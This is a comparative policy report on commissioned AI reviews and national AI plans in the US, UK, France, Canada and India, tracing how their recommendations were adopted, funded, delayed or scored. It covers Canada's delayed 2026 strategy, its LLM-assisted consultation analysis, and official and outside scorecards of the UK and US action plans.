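# What Government AI Policy Reviews Change: The Record in the US, UK, France, Canada and India

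## Commissioned AI reviews and the ways a recommendation takes effect

A commissioned review is a time-limited inquiry that a government or legislature requests and that ends in published recommendations. Governments use reviews for questions that no single ministry owns, such as artificial intelligence (AI), which affects research funding, defence, health records, schools and competition law. Between 2017 and 2025 the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and India ordered at least nine reviews or national plans on AI. Legislators wrote some of the resulting proposals into law, and finance ministries funded others. Some were never acted on, often without anyone having refused them.

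Ministers usually order a review for more than one reason. The most obvious is that they want advice. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of the French parliament, led an inquiry at the prime minister's request, and in the foreword to its report, Villani (2018) described the text as written to advise the government with a view to action. A review can also settle a dispute, or at least give ministers a neutral party to point to. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission, in *AI* (2024), spent the first part of its report on twelve questions from public debate, including whether to fear AI and whether it destroys jobs. It also took a side in an argument about regulators, advising against putting one French authority in charge of enforcing the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI systems, because the regulators of each sector needed to build up their own competence.

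Ordering a review also signals action. Canada's government presented its 2025 task force as part of a "30-day national sprint". In *Ce que révèle le Rapport Villani*, a post on his blog Opinions Libres, the French consultant Olivier Ezratty described with some weariness a ritual in which the state publishes a plan with dozens of measures, somebody presents it to the prime minister or the president, conferences follow, and the industry is thrilled that the highest authorities care about its subject.

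Delay is harder to document because no minister announces it as a motive. Outsiders can see only an answer that promises more discussion. In 2017, two reviewers delivered 18 recommendations on the British AI industry. The UK government's press release, *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017), committed ministers to considering them in talks towards a "potential" deal with the sector. That may have been ordinary caution, but for the first year or two outsiders cannot tell caution from stalling.

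### Who does the reviewing

Who writes the review affects how easily a government can ignore it. Congress created the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019. The NDAA sets US defence policy and is the main American example of a must-pass bill, one that the legislature passes every year and to which its members attach other measures. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the statute listed the subjects to examine, from workforce training to the risks of military use, and Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. The commission also had to work largely in the open. It streamed five plenary sessions, about 15 hours in all, and released more than 2,500 pages of material in response to freedom-of-information requests. Its members approved the final report unanimously, according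 to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). A president could not simply have dismissed the commissioners, because their mandate came from Congress.

A single adviser can work fast and need not bargain over every paragraph, but the resulting report's standing depends on the minister who commissioned it. Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, commissioned the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) from Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who also chaired a public research-funding agency. Villani was in a similar position but had a full-time team of seven. The computer scientist Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran an AI company, led the British review of 2017 together.

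An expert task force spreads the work over many people. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy Task Force* had 28 members and no named chair. Three or four members were assigned to each of eight themes, and each member was to consult a professional network. India's commerce ministry set up a task force in 2017 under V. Kamakoti, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, whose slide deck lists members from large companies, start-ups, universities, law, medicine, finance and government. The French commission of 2024 falls somewhere between these types. It had the name and breadth of a commission, but a prime minister created it and no statute protected it.

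Plans that officials write inside government only loosely fit the definition of a review. President Trump called for the US AI Action Plan in an executive order (a written instruction to federal agencies that a later president can revoke), and White House officials wrote it. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, wrote the country's 2018 national AI strategy. The people who write such a plan and the people who must accept it both work for the government, so nobody has to write a reply. A high acceptance rate for these plans is therefore weak evidence that advice persuades governments.

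The reviews are awkward to compare by size because only some of the reviewers numbered their proposals. Hall and Pesenti made 18 recommendations, Clifford 50 and the French commission 25. Villani's table of contents mixes proposals with chapter headings and numbers neither; Ezratty counted 135 proposals, 113 of them about the use of AI and its market within France. The NSCAI gave no total and spread its main recommendations over 16 chapters, with the detail in separate "blueprints". The White House counted more than 90 policy actions in its 2025 plan. The Indian task force's "six-part recommendation" is a journalist's count, reported in Analytics India Magazine. The table gives a number only where the reviewers supplied one.

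| Country | Review | Commissioned by | Led by | Year of report | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | National Security Commission on AI | Congress, by statute | Eric Schmidt (chair), Robert Work (vice chair) | 2021 | No total; 16 chapters |
| US | AI Action Plan | President Trump, by executive order | Michael Kratsios, David Sacks, Marco Rubio | 2025 | Not numbered |
| UK | Hall-Pesenti review | UK government, in its Digital Strategy | Wendy Hall, Jérôme Pesenti | 2017 | 18 |
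| UK | AI Opportunities Action Plan | Technology secretary Peter Kyle | Matt Clifford | 2025 | 50 |
| France | Villani report | Prime Minister Édouard Philippe | Cédric Villani | 2018 | Not numbered |
| France | AI Commission | Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne | Philippe Aghion, Anne Bouverot | 2024 | 25 |
| Canada | AI Strategy Task Force | Government of Canada | No chair named | 2025 (year of the sprint) | No total |
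| India | Task Force on AI | Ministry of Commerce and Industry | V. Kamakoti | 2018 | No total |
| India | National Strategy for AI | Finance minister, in the 2018 budget speech | NITI Aayog | 2018 | No total |

The percentage of recommendations carried out therefore means something different in each row. Clifford's 50 recommendations include small administrative steps, while one of the French commission's 25 covers the emergence of a European chip industry.

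### From commission to effect

A review takes effect in six steps, and a recommendation can stop at any of them. Somebody commissions the review, the reviewers publish a report, the government replies, officials or legislators turn the accepted parts into a legal or budgetary instrument, public bodies carry them out, and the next government keeps the result.

A review's brief can exclude some proposals from the start. Ministers asked Hall and Pesenti how AI could best thrive and grow in the UK, and their 18 proposals covered data, skills, research and business uptake. None would put a new legal duty on companies that develop AI. A government can also commission too much at once, so that an official who dislikes something in one report can cite another. While Kamakoti's task force was working, the Indian IT ministry had four AI committees of its own and NITI Aayog was also working on the subject,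 OpenGov Asia reported. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, the result was two government roadmaps in the same year.

Governments can easily welcome a vague recommendation but have trouble carrying it out. In *V Kamakoti committee on Artificial Intelligence only skims the surface*, Datta (2018) complained that the Indian task force gave only a glimpse of what the government should do, even on national security and ethics. The NSCAI, by contrast, supplied draft legislation and draft executive orders, so that a willing member of Congress had text to start from. The French commission gave each of its 25 recommendations a lead ministry and a five-year cost, and the costs total about €27 billion.

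Cost is a poor guide to difficulty, though. The commission estimated that four of its recommendations would cost nothing, including the one on making negotiation between employers and workers a tool for governing AI at work. That change would take years of effort from people no ministry controls. The Hall-Pesenti review also depended on people outside government. In the UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017), five of the 18 items are for universities, industry, or a trade association and its partners to carry out, with no role for government, so ministers can fund or urge the work but cannot order it.

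**Government response.** A government response is the official reply that sorts recommendations into accepted, partly accepted and refused. Kyle published his on the same day as Clifford's plan and announced it in a written statement, UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). The shared date suggests that Clifford and the government had settled most of their differences in private, so a reader cannot tell which ideas were dropped. The promises in the statement also vary widely in what they require. A minister can create an AI Energy Council by inviting people to a meeting, but expanding the state's own computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030 takes money from several successive budgets, some of which will be decided by people who did not make the promise.

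Accepting a recommendation doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Somebody has to put it into a form that requires or funds action, such as a statute, an executive order, a budget line or a regulator's rule. Yll Bajraktari, executive director of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), said the commissioners would use their remaining months to get specific proposals into the next National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. Congress had already put some of the commission's interim recommendations into the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, before the final report existed, so a recommendation can become law before the review is finished.

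The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, found in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the state could have used regulation, taxes, subsidies and partnerships to carry out its AI strategy, but used little except the budget. This favoured proposals that needed only money, such as new research institutes. Even budgeted plans were not always carried out. In the strategy's first phase, the government set aside €128 million for AI courses in higher education but committed none of it.

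**Delivery.** An output is something an administration can produce directly, such as guidance, a call for bids or a new office. An outcome is a change outside the administration, such as a working supercomputer or a trained worker. Governments tend to report outputs, because they come sooner and are under government control. Governments can fail to deliver either. In February 2025 French ministries began drawing up roadmaps for their own use of AI. They did not present them that June as planned because the content was too thin, according to the Cour des comptes. More than twenty bodies helped run the first phase of the French strategy, and over time its managers stopped tracking the indicators that would have shown whether it worked.

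A measure in force still has to outlast the people who adopted it, and political change can come early. Borne had left office by the time her commission reported, and the Assemblée nationale's record of a hearing on the report refers to her as the prime minister "de l'époque" (of that time). Some proposals need support from several successive governments. Villani wanted more women in digital degree courses, and Ezratty, who agreed, estimated that the plan would have to survive three more presidential elections before it produced results. Budgets and priorities can also change. The second phase of the French strategy ended up about a third smaller than the government had announced because public finances tightened, and officials moved some of what remained to generative AI after ChatGPT shifted priorities.

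### What can become of a recommendation

This report uses five terms for what can happen to a recommendation, and one invented example can illustrate them all. Suppose a commission recommends that a public laboratory test AI systems that read medical scans before hospitals buy them.

The recommendation becomes **binding** on a person or organization when a court or another authority can enforce it against them. If parliament bans the sale of untested systems to hospitals, the ban binds companies. If it orders the health minister to open the laboratory, the order binds the minister, and companies may still sell untested systems. An executive order that requires federal agencies to buy only tested systems for their own hospitals binds the agencies until a later president revokes it.

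A recommendation is **funded** when a budget pays for it. If the recommendation is for a testing laboratory, for example, the laboratory gets a building and staff, but manufacturers can choose whether to submit their systems. A measure can be funded without being binding, and the reverse. A legal duty to run a laboratory that has no budget may do less for patients than a well-funded laboratory that nobody has to use.

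**Adopted without force** means that the government has taken up the idea without requiring or funding action on it. For example, the health ministry publishes guidance advising hospitals to ask sellers for test results, or the official response marks the recommendation "accepted" but no binding rule or funding follows. The guidance can still matter if hospitals follow it, which an observer has to check.

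A recommendation has **lapsed** when nobody refused it but nobody is acting on it any more. For example, a ministry accepts a proposed laboratory, gives the file to an official who then changes jobs, and leaves the laboratory out of its next strategy. An open refusal is more useful to outsiders because it leaves a dated record, usually with a reason.

**Reversed** means adopted or funded, then cancelled. The laboratory opens, tests systems for two years and closes when a new government withdraws the grant.

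A recommendation can have several of these outcomes over time, so any judgment of it needs a date. A lapse is the hardest outcome to date because a delayed proposal and a forgotten one can look the same until somebody revives the proposal or recommends it again in a new review. In 2025 the Cour des comptes judged that about a third of Villani's recommendations remained largely undone after seven years, though officials had taken first steps on some of these.

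## Deadlines: when reviews report and when governments act

Reviewers tend to meet their deadlines, but ministers tend to miss the dates they then promise for a decision. The table below shows how far this held for recent reviews in four countries. The sample is small, and a different choice of steps would change the numbers.

If officials promised something within a period, such as "this year", we use the last day of that period as the due date. We treat spring as ending on 31 May. If a minister moved a date, we include both promises, because counting only the latest one would make almost any government look punctual.

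| Step | Ordered or promised | Due | Done | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: AI Commission's report | 19 September 2023 | 19 March 2024 | 13 March 2024 | 6 early |
| US: AI Action Plan | 23 January 2025 | 22 July 2025 | 23 July 2025 | 1 |
| Canada: task force reports | Late September 2025 | 31 October 2025 | By 3 December 2025 | 33 at most |
| UK: compute strategy | 13 January 2025 | 31 May 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 47 |
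| France: ministries' AI roadmaps | February 2025 | June 2025 | Not by the due date | Open |
| Canada: AI strategy, first promise | September 2025 | 31 December 2025 | 4 June 2026 | 155 |
| Canada: AI strategy, second promise | January 2026 | 31 March 2026 | 4 June 2026 | 65 |

The first three rows are reviews, and the rest are actions governments promised to take next. The table leaves out Matt Clifford's plan for the UK because its publication date is a poor guide to when he finished. Ministers commissioned the plan within days of the July 2024 election and published it with their reply on 13 January 2025, so that date shows when the government was ready.

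### Canada's thirty days and the seven months after them

In September 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, told a conference in Montreal that a refreshed national AI strategy would come later that year, "almost two years ahead of schedule", according to Global News' *Ottawa's 'refreshed' AI strategy delayed to next year, minister says* (2025). Late that month he appointed a 28-member task force and gave it a month to make proposals. A public consultation ran alongside it from 1 to 31 October.

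On 3 December Solomon told Parliament's Standing Committee on Science and Research that the strategy would arrive "in the new year", and repeated that this was almost two years early (*Evidence*, 2025). The claim makes sense only if Solomon was counting from an older timetable that ran to about the end of 2027. The strategy was late by the promise Solomon had made ten weeks earlier, and Solomon gave the committee no reason for the delay.

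The next date for the strategy's launch was the first quarter of 2026. When Solomon confirmed it in January, he would not say whether the strategy would come with any money (Osman, 2026, *Updated AI strategy to be Ottawa's focus in Q1, Solomon says*). On 31 March, the last day of the quarter, he said that other issues and parliamentary business had delayed the launch, and that the government was still open to adding measures (Hemmadi, 2026, *New AI strategy is 'ready to go' but delayed by world events*). On 4 May he gave a different reason, saying he was still consulting because AI's effects had changed since the autumn. He had recently met labour leaders, environmentalists and young people (Karadeglija, 2026, *Solomon says new federal AI strategy will track impact on jobs*).

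In late May, Prime Minister Mark Carney said the strategy would come the following week, according to Narcity's *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says*. He met that deadline, launching "AI for All" on 4 June 2026, 216 days after the consultation closed.

The volume of submissions explains only part of this. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* reports that it was the reason for moving the strategy into 2026. But Solomon's ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), published its summary of the submissions on 2 February (Baker McKenzie, 2026), 94 days after the consultation closed. A backlog of unread comments cannot explain the further 122 days the government took to release a strategy.

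### How the ministry read 11,300 submissions

The summary came out that quickly because language models did much of the analysis. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), more than 11,300 respondents gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions. Survey software first identified keywords, topics and sentiment. Ministry staff then built a second system that used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to clean the answers and sort them into themes and subthemes. People checked the results at several stages, and the ministry reported that the system put at least 90% of responses in the right category. Staff used the same approach on the task force reports and copied or paraphrased some of the models' output into the published summary.

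ISED said the method had saved months. It also called the result unbiased, which an outsider could not check from the summary. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, pointed out that the ministry had not published its prompts or explained what counted as a correct classification. ISED also wrote in the summary that respondents "strongly emphasized" attracting talent, but did not give the number of people who held this or any other view.

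BetaKit then did its own word count of the entries, published as *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*. The word "productivity" appeared in 21% of entries, while words related to ethics were the most common. The ministry's summary had given productivity more prominence than it had in this count. A word count is crude, since people can write about productivity without using the word, but anyone with the dataset can repeat it.

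Only 1,860 respondents named the sector they worked in, and 35% of those were in IT. An open letter criticised the short timetable and the number of industry people on the task force, and led to a rival public consultation that stayed open until mid-March. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the legal scholar Scassa argued that short deadlines favour people with time and resources, and noted that the public got no extension even though the task force reports did not appear until February. That complaint looks stronger in hindsight because the government, citing urgency, gave the public 31 days and then took seven months to decide. It could have doubled the consultation period without delaying its decision.

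The task force's 28 members wrote 32 reports. The ministry's web page, ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, says that some members sent in more than one. The AI Governance Tracker's *Engagements on Canada's next AI Strategy* counts 28 reports, which is the number of members, while most other accounts give 32.

### What the task force asked for and what it got

The 28 task force members wrote separate memos and did not have to agree. This is one reason they could finish so quickly, but it left the ministry to reconcile the memos. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*, for which a reporter read all 348 pages, found broad agreement among members that Canada does excellent AI research, turns too little of it into business and lacks computing capacity of its own.

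They disagreed about the remedies, sometimes flatly, so a minister could find support in their advice for nearly any decision. Daniel Debow, who chairs the advocacy group Build Canada, wanted light rules and no revival of the AI bill that had died in Parliament. Mary Wells, the dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, wanted tiers of risk, red lines for deployment, and an independent regulator or commissioner to monitor the government's own use of AI. David Naylor of the University of Toronto advised against creating new agencies for AI.

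According to *Ottawa advised to choose champions and spend big to build AI industry* (Hemmadi, 2026), Michael Serbinis, who runs the health technology company League, asked for $9 billion in new investment funds (all sums in this section are in Canadian dollars). Patrick Pichette of the investment firm Inovia Capital wanted the government to give Cohere, Canada's main developer of large language models, contracts worth over $1 billion each. Inovia is a major investor in Cohere.

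The table sets some of the proposals beside the closest commitments in ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

| Proposal | Proposed by | Closest commitment in AI for All | New money attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment funds worth $9 billion | Michael Serbinis | Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which can take equity stakes | $500 million |
| "Moonshots" or missions in chosen sectors | Ajay Agrawal, Cari Covent | AI Missions Program, starting with health | $200 million |
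| Domestic computing facilities | Garth Gibson, Marc Etienne Ouimette | A public supercomputer; more help for small firms to pay for computing | $700 million, for the help to firms |
| Security added to the remit of the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Shelly Bruce | More capacity to track risks and evaluate models | $50 million |
| A larger AI Chairs programme for researchers | Michael Bowling | Growth from 130 to nearly 200 chairs | No sum given |
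| A national AI literacy strategy | Diane Gutiw | National AI Literacy Initiative | No sum given |
| Government as a customer of Canadian firms | Sonia Sennik and others | Government as "strategic anchor customer" | No sum given |
| Lower capital gains tax for founders | Daniel Debow, Adam Keating | Finance department to explore ways to encourage reinvestment | None |

Serbinis got about one-eighteenth of the money the memo requested, although the strategy also allows for investment from a separate sovereign wealth fund. On the supercomputer row, CFJC Today, a local news site, noted that the strategy contained no new money for computing infrastructure and relied on $2 billion the government had already announced.

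The government did not adopt several of the more specific proposals. Pichette wanted it to make the eight largest pension funds invest a share of their assets in Canadian technology, but the strategy has no such rule. Nor does it include the kind of regulator Wells described. Natiea Vinson of the First Nations Technology Council asked for $5.2 billion to close the gap in internet access for First Nations by 2030, and the government made a general commitment to fibre and satellite links without giving a figure. Keating, the head of the software company CoLab, wanted public lenders to stop backing start-ups directly, but the government created its own fund to buy stakes in them.

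The proposals that survived were mostly ones ministers already favoured. BetaKit observed that the consultation summary echoed positions Solomon and Carney had taken before the consultation began, including support for domestic computing capacity and better access to capital. One possible exception is the proposal from Sam Ramadori, of the AI safety non-profit LawZero, for a coalition of middle powers to pool money, computing and research. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance along those lines in February 2026, and the strategy commits to expanding it, though diplomats may have had the idea first. The strategy's foreword mentions insights from the task force, but the government did not go through the proposals one by one, so the resemblance in the table is weak evidence of influence.

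*Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (BetaKit, 2026) puts the new spending at $2.3 billion, which roughly matches the total of the individual sums in the strategy. More than half, $1.25 billion, tops up three existing programmes: the fund that subsidises computing for small firms, a regional programme for AI adoption, and the AI Safety Institute. This is a sensible way to spend quickly because the offices and application forms already exist, but it also means the strategy created less than its list of announcements suggests.

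The government promised privacy and online safety bills but set no firm date for them. In *AI for All, Details to Follow*, published the day the strategy came out, law professor Geist (2026) objected that spending was the easy part and that ministers had put off the hard choices about law. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* also noted the lack of timelines. The ledger above can include only promises with dates, so it makes governments that avoid setting dates look better than they should.

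The government began releasing some of the money within five months of the launch. On 9 September, 97 days after the launch, Solomon opened the National AI Literacy Initiative with $13 million (Friesen, 2026, *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy*). Its target for schoolteachers had grown from more than 3,000 in the strategy to more than 50,000. On 15 October, Solomon announced a further $500 million of AI funding (MobileSyrup, 2026, *Federal government announces $500 million round of AI funding*). By the end of that month, the government had expanded its support for AI adoption in the Prairie provinces (Kervin, 2026, *Ottawa expands AI support across the Prairies*). These are still outputs, and the strategy's main targets, 250,000 jobs by 2031 and 60% of businesses using AI by 2034, are years away.

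### Why the decision slips when the review does not

The US AI Action Plan avoided the problem because it was both the review and the decision. President Trump's order of 23 January 2025 allowed 180 days, and the White House published the plan on day 181. It also asked for public comments and received more than 10,000, so a large consultation need not add five months. The plan was quick because White House officials wrote it for a president who had already told them its purpose. The plan also had no budget of its own, and the president left much of the detail to executive orders with their own deadlines.

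Waiting for budgets seems to explain much of the delay elsewhere. In its reply to Clifford, the UK government promised a long-term strategy for computing capacity by spring 2025, and said it would keep developing its response ahead of that spring's Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. Five of Clifford's first six recommendations depended on that strategy. The Treasury published the Spending Review on 11 June, and the technology department published the strategy as the *UK Compute Roadmap* on 17 July. It's hard to see how officials could have committed to a ten-year plan before they knew their budget. The roadmap came four days after the six-month deadline Clifford had proposed, and weeks after the spring deadline ministers had set themselves.

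The same explanation fits Canada's timing, though no minister gave it. The consultation closed on 31 October 2025 and the finance minister presented the budget on 4 November, far too soon for the proposals to affect it. The next fiscal statement, in April 2026, contained the strategy's six main themes, and the strategy followed in June with the new money. To have a funded strategy by December, the government would have had to run the sprint in the summer.

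In France, an election delayed the government's response. The commission reported slightly ahead of its six-month deadline, but President Macron dissolved the National Assembly three months after the report, and the country had three prime ministers between the report and the end of 2024. Ministries did not start on their own AI roadmaps until February 2025, about eleven months after the commission reported. The June date was missed for a separate reason, thin content. Elections can also speed up reviews, as in Britain, where Clifford got his commission because a new government wanted a plan quickly.

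The subject may also change while ministers wait, as Solomon said in May 2026. By then, public discussion in Canada had moved towards safety and social effects. The strategy published in June had labour commitments that fit those later meetings, including six "Workforce Alliances" of governments, employers and unions. The delay may have improved the strategy. But AI keeps changing, so a minister who would rather not decide yet can always give that as a reason to wait.

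Disputes between ministries are the hardest cause of delay to establish, because officials conduct them in private and publicly cite scheduling problems. Canada's cabinet discussed the AI plans at a retreat in January 2026, but the public record doesn't show who objected to what. There is slightly more evidence in the British reply to Clifford's proposal for a set of copyright-cleared British media that AI developers could license for training. The culture and technology departments answered jointly, partly agreed, and promised to "consider the potential role of government" by spring.

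## Acceptance and official scorecards: the UK and US action plans

The UK and US AI action plans, both published in 2025, were each publicly scored just over a year later. In January 2026, 381 days after publishing Matt Clifford's plan, the UK government reported that it had met 38 of the 50 actions, or 76%. In August 2026, 400 days after the White House published the US AI Action Plan, the Wilson Center, a Washington policy institute, rated 7 of 103 recommendations complete, or 7%, in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Much of the gap comes from differences in what each scorer counted as success.

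### What ministers agreed to

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) answered each of Clifford's 50 recommendations in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025). It agreed with 47 and partially agreed with two, which proposed creating a copyright-cleared set of British media and using the immigration system to attract graduates of the best AI universities. On the remaining one, about copyright law and AI training, it wrote only that the government had launched a consultation. Law firms have reported both 47 and 48 acceptances; subtracting only the two partial acceptances from 50 gives 48. Six months later, the minister Feryal Clark stated in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to a parliamentary question, that the government had accepted all 50.

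The UK government marked several recommendations "agree" but promised less than Clifford had asked for. He wanted ministers to require all regulators to publish annual reports on how they had enabled AI innovation, and the government promised to request such reports from regulators with significant AI activities. He wanted a 10-year investment commitment for computing, and the government agreed to a 10-year roadmap. The plan also called for a commitment to fund regulators' AI skills, and the government replied that departments would talk to their regulators about what they needed.

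In about 15 of the 47 acceptances, officials promised mainly to explore, scope or consider something. For 20 of the 50 recommendations, the delivery date is for an update or further details. That was reasonable with the Spending Review still months away, but it also made the plan easier to complete. For example, a department that promised to scope options for a new way of buying AI can keep that promise even if no one buys AI differently.

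### From "commitments met" to "delivered"

The government published its score on 29 January 2026 in a progress report and an interactive dashboard with a status for each action. The prime minister's data science team built the dashboard, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. In the foreword to the progress report, Liz Kendall, who had replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary, wrote that the government had met 38 of the 50 actions. Two pages later, the government made the narrower claim that it had met "our commitments against" 38 of them.

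The narrower wording matters because the commitments were often smaller than the recommendations. Influence's *January AI policy update* (2026), a round-up for public relations professionals, dropped that wording and reported that 76% of the plan had been delivered.

The government counted its commitment on growth zones as met, although officials reported no finished data centre in any of them. Growth zones are areas where the government offers data-centre builders better access to power and help with planning approval. By the day of the score, ministers had designated five: Oxfordshire, the North East, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire. They designated Lanarkshire that same morning. Officials listed moving the zones "from designation to delivery" as work for the coming year.

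The claimed benefits also grew between two documents published on the same day. Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone and AI Opportunities Action Plan*, told Parliament that the zones were expected to support up to 15,000 jobs and at least £28 billion of private investment. The progress report described the zones as already "creating more than 15,000 jobs", presenting the forecast as an achievement and its upper limit as a minimum.

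Clifford asked ministers to expand the AI Research Resource, a network of public supercomputers for researchers and small firms, at least twentyfold by 2030. The UK government announced in an infographic that AI computing capacity had risen tenfold between 2024 and 2025, from 2 to 21 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), and gave a 2030 target of 420. Twenty times 21 is 420, so the twentyfold expansion appears to be measured from the 2025 level, after the tenfold rise.

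Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer that officials switched on in that period, was not Clifford's idea either. In its January 2025 response, DSIT already said that researchers would soon be using it. The government has committed £2 billion to the rest of the expansion, though British ministers have cancelled announced computing projects before.

Other actions were completed as specified but led only to a further step. Clifford recommended appointing champions in key industries to work with government on plans for adopting AI. Ministers had named eight by January 2026. The champions' plans, published that June in the Cabinet Office's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), consist of further recommendations that will need their own response.

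### The twelve unmet actions

Neither the progress report nor Narayan's statement lists the 12 actions that the government had not met. The law firm Lewis Silkin gives the clearest account of where they cluster, reporting that the government had met only half of its commitments on regulation. *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, likewise reports that ministers had met only some of those commitments.

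The claim fits the government's own text. The regulation part of the plan has eight recommendations, and the progress report describes finished steps on four:

- £240 million for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models
- two funds, worth £3.6 million and £8.9 million, to build up regulators' skills
- strategic guidance from ministers to regulators
- a roadmap and an £11 million fund for AI assurance, meaning independent checks that a system works as its seller claims

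The other four look unfinished:

- Officials had not begun to reform copyright law for AI training.
- Work on regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision, was continuing. The largest one had got as far as a call for evidence.
- Regulators had yet to publish their first plans for enabling AI innovation.
- The progress report does not mention the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI research institute, whose future role was the subject of the eighth recommendation.

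This is a reconstruction, and the dashboard may divide the eight differently. If four of the eight regulation actions were met, the government met 34 of the other 42, or 81%, and regulation accounts for a third of the unmet actions. The count is also generous to one of the four finished items. Officials agreed to support the AI Security Institute, and in the same answer they promised to consult on a law for the most powerful AI models and to put the institute on a statutory footing. The institute received its money, but the progress report doesn't mention either promise.

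Eight of the 50 actions had delivery dates after January 2026, from spring 2026 to the financial year 2030/31. Even if all eight were among the 12 unmet actions, the other four were past the government's own delivery dates.

### The copyright recommendation

AI developers copy and analyse huge quantities of text and images to train their models, a practice lawyers call text and data mining. EU law allows it for commercial purposes unless the owner of the work opts out. UK law has no such general permission, and Clifford asked ministers to make the British regime at least as competitive as the EU's.

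In the response, officials offered only the consultation and gave "end of 2024" as the delivery date, so the government had technically kept its promise before publishing it. The government could have claimed this action as met, but the dashboard showed that work on reform had yet to begin, according to *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a February briefing by the law firm CMS. The best evidence that the scoring was more than a formality is that, in this case, the scorers held the government to Clifford's recommendation, which was much harder to meet than what ministers had promised.

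One reason for the standstill may be that the EU's direction had become less clear. Lewis Silkin pointed out that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee had just backed full transparency and fair payment for rights holders whose work trains AI. A government that wanted to match the EU could no longer be sure whether to loosen or tighten its law.

A related proposal, for a licensed set of British media, got further than copyright reform, although ministers had accepted it only in part. By January 2026 the UK government was piloting a Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for digitised collections, with 12 institutions including the National Archives and the Natural History Museum. The exchange needed willing museums and some money, but it did not require ministers to choose publicly between two industries, as copyright reform does.

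### An outside audit of the American plan

The US plan had no numbered list of recommendations, so the Wilson Center had to compile its own to score the plan. It counted 103, while the White House counted more than 90, and the total therefore involved judgement.

The auditors gave credit only where a published document, programme, contract or decision showed that agencies had acted. They judged that by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven recommendations and partly implemented 54. Work was in progress on nine, and 33 were "not publicly verifiable". Agencies may have done some of the work on those 33 in secret, a possibility the auditors acknowledged for biosecurity, and some agencies may have done nothing.

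The headline therefore depends on which groups a reader adds up.

| What counts as success | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US: complete only | 7 of 103 | 7% |
| US: complete or partly implemented | 61 of 103 | 59% |
| US: the same, plus work in progress | 70 of 103 | 68% |
| US: complete or partly implemented, leaving out the unverifiable | 61 of 70 | 87% |
| UK: "met", as the government judged it | 38 of 50 | 76% |

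The third that can't be verified widens the range further. If agencies had finished all 33 out of public view, the strict score would be 39% and the score with partial credit would be 91%. A White House official could defend a score above Britain's 76%, and a critic could defend 7%, without either misstating a fact.

The Wilson Center found that departments did best on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document, and less well on those that depended on construction, money from Congress, or agreement with companies and foreign governments. The Department of Labor published a framework for AI literacy and opened an apprenticeship portal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, published evaluations of several Chinese models, though the auditors could not tell whether any agency had used them in a decision.

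On infrastructure, the Department of Energy chose four federal sites for data centres, and its nuclear security agency picked a company to negotiate a lease at one of them, Savannah River in South Carolina. Two data-centre projects entered a federal fast track for permits, and the energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting very large users. The auditors found no completed data centre, no new megawatts and no measurable cut in waiting times that they could credit to the plan. On exports, the Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its programme for selling American AI abroad but had not publicly named any priority packages.

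The auditors blamed the difficulty of building anything in the US in recent decades rather than the administration. Thirteen months is also a short time to build a power line. Both points are fair, but they mean that a one-year score will favour plans that call for documents over plans that call for construction.

Partial credit was also common because many recommendations bundle several requests. The US plan asked agencies to widen access to computing power, partly through a shared national resource for researchers and partly by helping to create a financial market for trading computing capacity. The shared resource has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, but the government has not created the market. "Partly implemented" is an accurate label for the pair, but it doesn't show which request was carried out.

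### Scoring outputs and outcomes

The seven American recommendations marked complete are all outputs, and so are most of the British actions marked met. The table scores eight of Clifford's recommendations twice, once by what the government set up and once by what had changed outside government. The eight come from different parts of the plan, but officials presented progress on all of them in January 2026, so the sample overstates the government's overall progress.

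| Recommendation | Output by January 2026 | Outcome by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expand public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030 | Partly: £2 billion in commitments | Partly: one new supercomputer running |
| Set up AI growth zones | Yes: five zones | None reported |
| Identify at least five high-impact public datasets | Partly: over £100 million for a National Data Library, and a call for ideas | None reported |
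| Launch a flagship AI scholarship | Yes: a master's scheme at nine universities | No student numbers reported |
| Build a headhunting team for elite researchers | Yes: a team at work | Partly: over 100 technical staff at the AI Security Institute |
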